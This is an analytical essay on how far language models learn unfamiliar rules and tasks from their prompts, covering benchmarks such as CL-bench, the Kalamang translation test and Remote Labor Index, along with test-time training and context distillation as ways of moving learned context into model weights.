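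Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, gives some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4, roughly level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised or guessed them rather than discovered them by acting. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. We would expect both results if Opus 5 recognises familiar kinds of world more readily than it learns new ones, but two puzzles are not much evidence.

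Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the competition results than for Rodionov's results on the public games, because the entries ran offline on games that the organisers had kept private. Familiarity with the genre could still have helped the entries. The human players had a similar advantage, since most people have played video games before.

A better test would use games that look familiar but break the usual conventions. For example, a key might lock doors, and touching an enemy might restore health. An agent that relied on recognition would start with the wrong rules. The number of actions it took to abandon them would measure how well it can learn from its own failures.

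## How far learning from context goes in practical work

Practical work usually involves messier material than a hidden grid or a video game. A new employee might receive a product manual, a set of company rules and a folder of old emails, and have to act on them the same day. Companies already put similar material in language models' prompts. A language model that could build a world model of an unfamiliar business from this material should be able to handle cases the prompt doesn't mention.

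### Applying invented rules

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from context with 500 long prompts and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each prompt and its tasks. To stop models from answering from memory, they invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or chose niche and very recent documents. GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without this material. The prompts averaged about 10,000 tokens and contained everything needed for the tasks, so models didn't have to search for anything.

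One prompt contains the documentation for an invented drone-delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that isn't in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the command was missing and refused. But the safe alternative it wrote left out a required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four grading criteria.

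Each task had 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer had to meet all of them. The best of the ten models in the original tests, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. GPT-5.1 ignored something relevant in the prompt in 55% of its failed answers, misapplied something in 62% and broke a formatting rule in 35%, and a single answer could contain all three errors. Better models tended to ignore less of the prompt, but they misapplied it about as often as the others. This loosely resembles the hidden-grid results, in which models encoded a structure but made little use of it. However, a model can also misapply a rule because it misread the rule.

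The strict grading makes the scores look worse than the answers were. If a model meets each criterion 76% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all the criteria on a 17-criterion task only about 1% of the time. To pass half of such tasks, it would have to meet each criterion 96% of the time. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria and passed 22.6% of the tasks. That is far more than 1%, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

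It failed 281 tasks, or 15% of the total, because of a single criterion. In three quarters of these near misses, that criterion was what Zhong and colleagues call a local specification, a rule about what a valid answer must look like or do. For example, a prompt might describe how to monitor a stream of events and mention in passing that the log must contain one exact label whenever an event number is skipped. A model that spots the missing number but leaves out the label fails the task. Specifications make up 55% of all the criteria, while facts make up 23% and the rest are unclear, so we would expect many of the near misses to involve specifications.

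Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for improving the answers, such as retrieving relevant passages or having the model criticise its own draft. None raised the score by more than one percentage point. They then had GPT-5.1 list the prompt's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and repair any violations, which raised the score to 28.1%. When the lists didn't match the task, the score fell below where it had started, so the extra work alone can't explain the gain.

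| What the prompt contains | GPT-5.1 answering directly | GPT-5.1 listing the rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as an invented financial product | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| A system of rules, such as a new game or programming language | 23.2% | 25.2% |
| A procedure, such as a product manual | 21.1% | 29.2% |
| Data or a simulated environment, from which to infer patterns | 18.2% | 21.2% |

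The method helped least with rule systems and with data, the two categories closest to building a world model. The data category has the fewest tasks and the noisiest scores, though, so this is limited evidence that models can follow a checklist but can't work with an unfamiliar system. Within that category, Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 solved 31% of tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall average, but 17% of those based on observational data. Their conclusion that models find it harder to infer laws than to apply stated ones may therefore depend a lot on the kind of data.

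A CL-bench score depends on several abilities, so a low score is rather weak evidence that a language model has failed to build a world model from the prompt. For example, a person who understood the drone system perfectly could still forget the airspace request.

Scores have risen slowly since then. *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026) reports 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi-K3. It has no results for OpenAI's or Anthropic's latest models, which might do much better.

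Everyday material seems to be harder still. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, exercise logs and similar records. In one, a book club planning a dinner changes its plans several times in a long group chat, and the model has to work out the final date, the venue and who is coming. In April GPT-5.4 did best, at 19.3%, and models often confused who was who in group chats. By September Hy4-preview had reached 21.5%. Models did worse on longer prompts in the original CL-bench, but length mattered little in *CL-bench Life*. The hard part seems to be piecing together scattered and contradictory remarks.

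### Learning a language from a grammar book

A well-known earlier test used Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, so a model can't have learned much of it in training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

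Those models could read only part of the book at once. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. This became a popular example of a model learning a new skill entirely from its prompt. (Being able to read a whole book is no guarantee of using it well, as Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, point out about long inputs in general.)

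But a grammar book contains both explanations and examples, and Aycock and colleagues tested them separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). One prompt contained only the book's example sentences with their translations, and another contained the rest of the book. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. They also trained a conventional translation program on the sentence pairs, and it did about as well as a language model given the book.

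In one of the book's examples, "Bal se sorat koraru" means "The dog has bitten the fish". "Bal" is "dog", "sor" is "fish", and the ending "-at" marks the thing bitten. A model that has seen this sentence and its translation can translate similar sentences by matching words, but to say that the fish has bitten the dog, it has to move the ending to the other noun. It could learn this from an explanation of the ending or from enough examples, and the results suggest that models relied on examples.

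The finding is evidence against those models having studied the grammar and then applied it. They may still have done more than match words, because a learner can infer a rule from examples, as children do without reading a grammar. The translation scores also measure grammar poorly, since a translation can get most of the words right and the grammar wrong. A better test would score only sentences that word matching gets wrong, such as those that swap the usual subject and object. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of the explanations.

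### The argument for changing the weights

Even a model that used its prompt perfectly would start each new conversation without what it had learned in earlier ones. This is the main point of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast, and found that they were often fairly good from the start but, unlike a new employee, didn't improve with months of feedback.

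Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student gets one attempt, and as soon as it goes wrong, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. No instructions would be good enough, because much of the skill is hard to put into words. Patel accepts that a model can pick up a user's preferences during a long session, but points out that it loses this understanding when the session ends. Written summaries keep only some of it.

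Measured by reading time, a million-token prompt can hold roughly a working week of experience. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Some models can now read several million tokens, but an experienced employee has had years of working weeks. However, most of what happens in a working week isn't worth remembering, and good notes could compress it a great deal.

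Better notes wouldn't address a deeper version of this worry. When people learn a subject, they use early ideas to learn later ones. Someone who has practised algebra for a year no longer has to look up what an equation is, and can give full attention to calculus. A model with fixed weights has to handle every new idea using operations it learned in training. If a prompt introduces one new concept and then builds ten more on it, the model may run into the problem described earlier, in which a structure forms too late in the layers for the model to use.

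This argument isn't decisive either, because a computer can run new programs without new circuits. If training has given a model operations that are general enough, it may be able to build on new ideas without changing its weights, especially if it can write down intermediate results. How general those operations are is an empirical question, and the answer has been changing quickly.

### The reply from the laboratories

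Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan reported poor scores on CL-bench, but they are optimistic about learning from context. They argue that a good prompt can make a model a specialist immediately. Changing the weights for each new subject, by contrast, is expensive and can make a model forget other things. They see even the 23.7% as a sign of a real, early ability to learn on the spot, because the tasks involved entirely fictional legal systems and long, unfamiliar procedures.

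According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli teknoloji devinden çapıcı yapay zeka tespiti*, Tencent says the big open question is how to make models retain knowledge from a prompt.

One answer is to let the model keep notes. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck over a long run. Letting the model save notes in files improved its play three times as much as it had for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that newer models are better at deciding what to write down or at using it later. It also fits the results from the unfamiliar video games described earlier, where models scored far higher when they could keep their reasoning. But Slay the Spire has been popular for years, so the model probably knew the rules and many good strategies from training. The notes may have helped it keep track of what it was doing without teaching it anything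 about the game's world.

Koh (2026), in *Context Language Models*, goes further and treats the whole context as a file that the model can rewrite. The model, rather than outside software, decides which old material to keep, summarise or delete. With existing models and no extra training, this gave 11.4% higher accuracy than the best earlier methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult document searches, with 21.5% less computation. On a separate 12-hour test, scores were 5% higher with 59% less computation. Training the model to manage its context improved results further.

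Better management helps with Patel's complaint about summaries, but a model that doesn't yet understand a new field may still delete the detail that would later have corrected its misunderstanding. A person can make the same mistake with notes, but usually remembers some of what the notes left out.

Developers might not need to teach a model each new job if they can train it broadly to learn jobs from documents. *Learning to Learn from Context* tests this idea with a 35-billion-parameter model. The researchers took 3,515 public documents and had a language model change the names and numbers, renumber the sections and shuffle the lists, so that what a model remembered of the original would conflict with the new version. In one check, a model without access to the document answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly before the rewriting, but scored nearly zero afterward.

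The researchers then generated questions and had another model answer each one with and without the document. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of grading criteria met with and without it, they kept a question only if

p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40.

Training on about 10,000 such examples raised the smaller model's CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%, and a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for meeting more criteria raised it to 24.6%. That put it level with Qwen3.8-2.4T, a model with about 70 times as many parameters. Its scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed. This is good evidence that a model can get better at using a prompt without learning more facts.

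The improvement may be partly specific to the test. The researchers followed CL-bench's list of subject areas and used similar grading criteria, and the model also improved a lot at following instructions in general. They trained a second version on answers from a different model, and after reinforcement learning it did as well as the first on CL-bench, at 24.5%. But little of what it had learned from altered documents carried over to CL-bench Life, which tests everyday tasks with material such as group chats and exercise logs. It scored 9.1% there, compared with 13.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the untrained model.

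### Freelance projects and company rules

The strongest practical evidence for the optimists comes from paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and data visualisations, with the client's brief and files. An agent succeeded if judges thought its work was at least as good as what a human professional had delivered. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A little over a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%.

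This is a huge improvement, and it shows that models can now do a good deal of work that people pay for. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that the lack of lasting memory would keep them from useful work of this kind was wrong, or at least too pessimistic. (Patel's main claim was about replacing employees who learn on the job, which a single project doesn't test.)

It's less clear what the score shows about learning new worlds. The agent has to understand a new brief from each client, but the work takes place in a mostly familiar world. In training, a model has seen many floor plans, charts and animations, along with the software that makes them and advice about what clients like. It may only have to recognise a familiar kind of world and fill in a few details from the brief, such as the size of the rooms or the colours of a logo.

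The differences between models support this reading. Anthropic reports scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the model before Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The briefs gave each model the same amount of information, so Fable 5.2's jump to 41.3% must have come from changes to the model or the way it ran. The score doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 got better at learning from a brief, or at drawing floor plans or checking its work whatever the brief.

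Experimenters could test how much an agent learns from context by giving it a series of projects from one invented client with odd habits. The client might number floors from the top down, use a private file format and reject any drawing that breaks an unwritten rule. If the agent's tenth project were much better than its first, and the improvement disappeared when its notes were taken away, the agent would have learned something about that client's world. This would be a fairer test of Patel's claim than a set of unrelated projects.

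HANDBOOK.md, which has a leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, comes a little closer. It requires agents to follow long company policies while using workplace software. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Fable 5.1 with 47.1%, while Gemini 4 Argon has 36.6%. Even recent models are far from reliable at following a long set of local rules, though they may well do better than most new employees on their first day. It would help to know how people score on the same tasks.

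For an employer, reliability on ordinary work often matters more than the ability to learn something unfamiliar. A model might learn an invented legal system very well from a prompt and still be useless to a law firm because it misses one deadline in twenty.

### Moving the context into the weights

Developers could also let a model learn from a prompt and then store what it learned in its weights. That would no longer be in-context learning, but the knowledge would outlast the conversation. The model might also use the knowledge more easily, because it could be available from the early layers.

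The simplest method is to continue training the model on the new documents. But this mainly teaches it to predict their text, so it may be able to recite a manual without being able to apply it. Training on a narrow set of documents can also damage unrelated abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Test-time training temporarily changes a model to help it solve one problem. Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles described earlier. For each puzzle, they held out one solved example at a time as a practice question, made more practice questions by rotating and flipping the grids, and briefly trained a small set of extra weights on them. The model then answered the real question. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles this way, and in some comparisons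 test-time training raised a model's accuracy to up to six times what it was without it.

Test-time training requires a separate training run for every puzzle, and each run produces extra weights that are of little use for the next puzzle. It shows that changing the weights can get more out of a few examples than just putting them in the context, but it doesn't provide the lasting expertise that Patel had in mind.

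Context distillation is meant to last. A teacher, which is a model with the document in its prompt, answers questions. A student, often a copy of the same model, learns to give the same answers without the document. If T is the teacher's probability for each possible next token y and S is the student's, training reduces

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(y) × log(S(y) / T(y)),

which is zero when the two agree.

Suppose a company manual requires a manager's approval for any refund above $100, and a customer wants $150 back. The teacher, which has the manual in its context, gives a 90% probability to asking a manager and 10% to refunding the money at once. The student doesn't have the manual and starts at 50% for each, so the formula gives 0.51. After training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the formula gives 0.04. After training on enough questions about refunds, complaints and deliveries, the student should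 behave as if the manual were in its context.

In older versions of this method, the student learned from answers the teacher had written. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. This method beat the older ones on mathematics problems and text games, where the document was a set of lessons drawn from the model's earlier attempts. It also did less damage to the model's other abilities.

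Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use almost the same idea in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their teacher is the model itself with a worked demonstration in its prompt. The student learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less. One model could also learn several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Training took roughly two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and about four times as long, because the student has to write out answers.

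Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often people will use the knowledge. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, reading a 65,000-token manual, the length of the longest prompts in CL-bench, costs $0.52. If the service has already processed the manual and stored the result, each further reading costs about 1.3 cents. Reading the manual for a thousand questions would then cost around $14, excluding the answers and any storage charge. At that price, few companies would retrain a model just to save on reading. Better reasons to change the weights are to store more experience than a prompt can hold and to make that experience easier to use.

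A mistake in the weights is also harder to correct than one in a prompt. If the refund limit changes to $200, someone can edit one line of the manual in the prompt. A distilled model needs more training, and the old limit may still affect its answers to related questions, such as how much cash to keep in the till.

Distillation also can't make up for poor learning from context, because the student can learn only what the teacher shows. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, a small model that was weak at learning from its prompt did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, and larger models gained more. If a teacher reads a walk through a hidden grid and can't use the grid to answer questions, its student will learn the wrong answers and store them in its weights.
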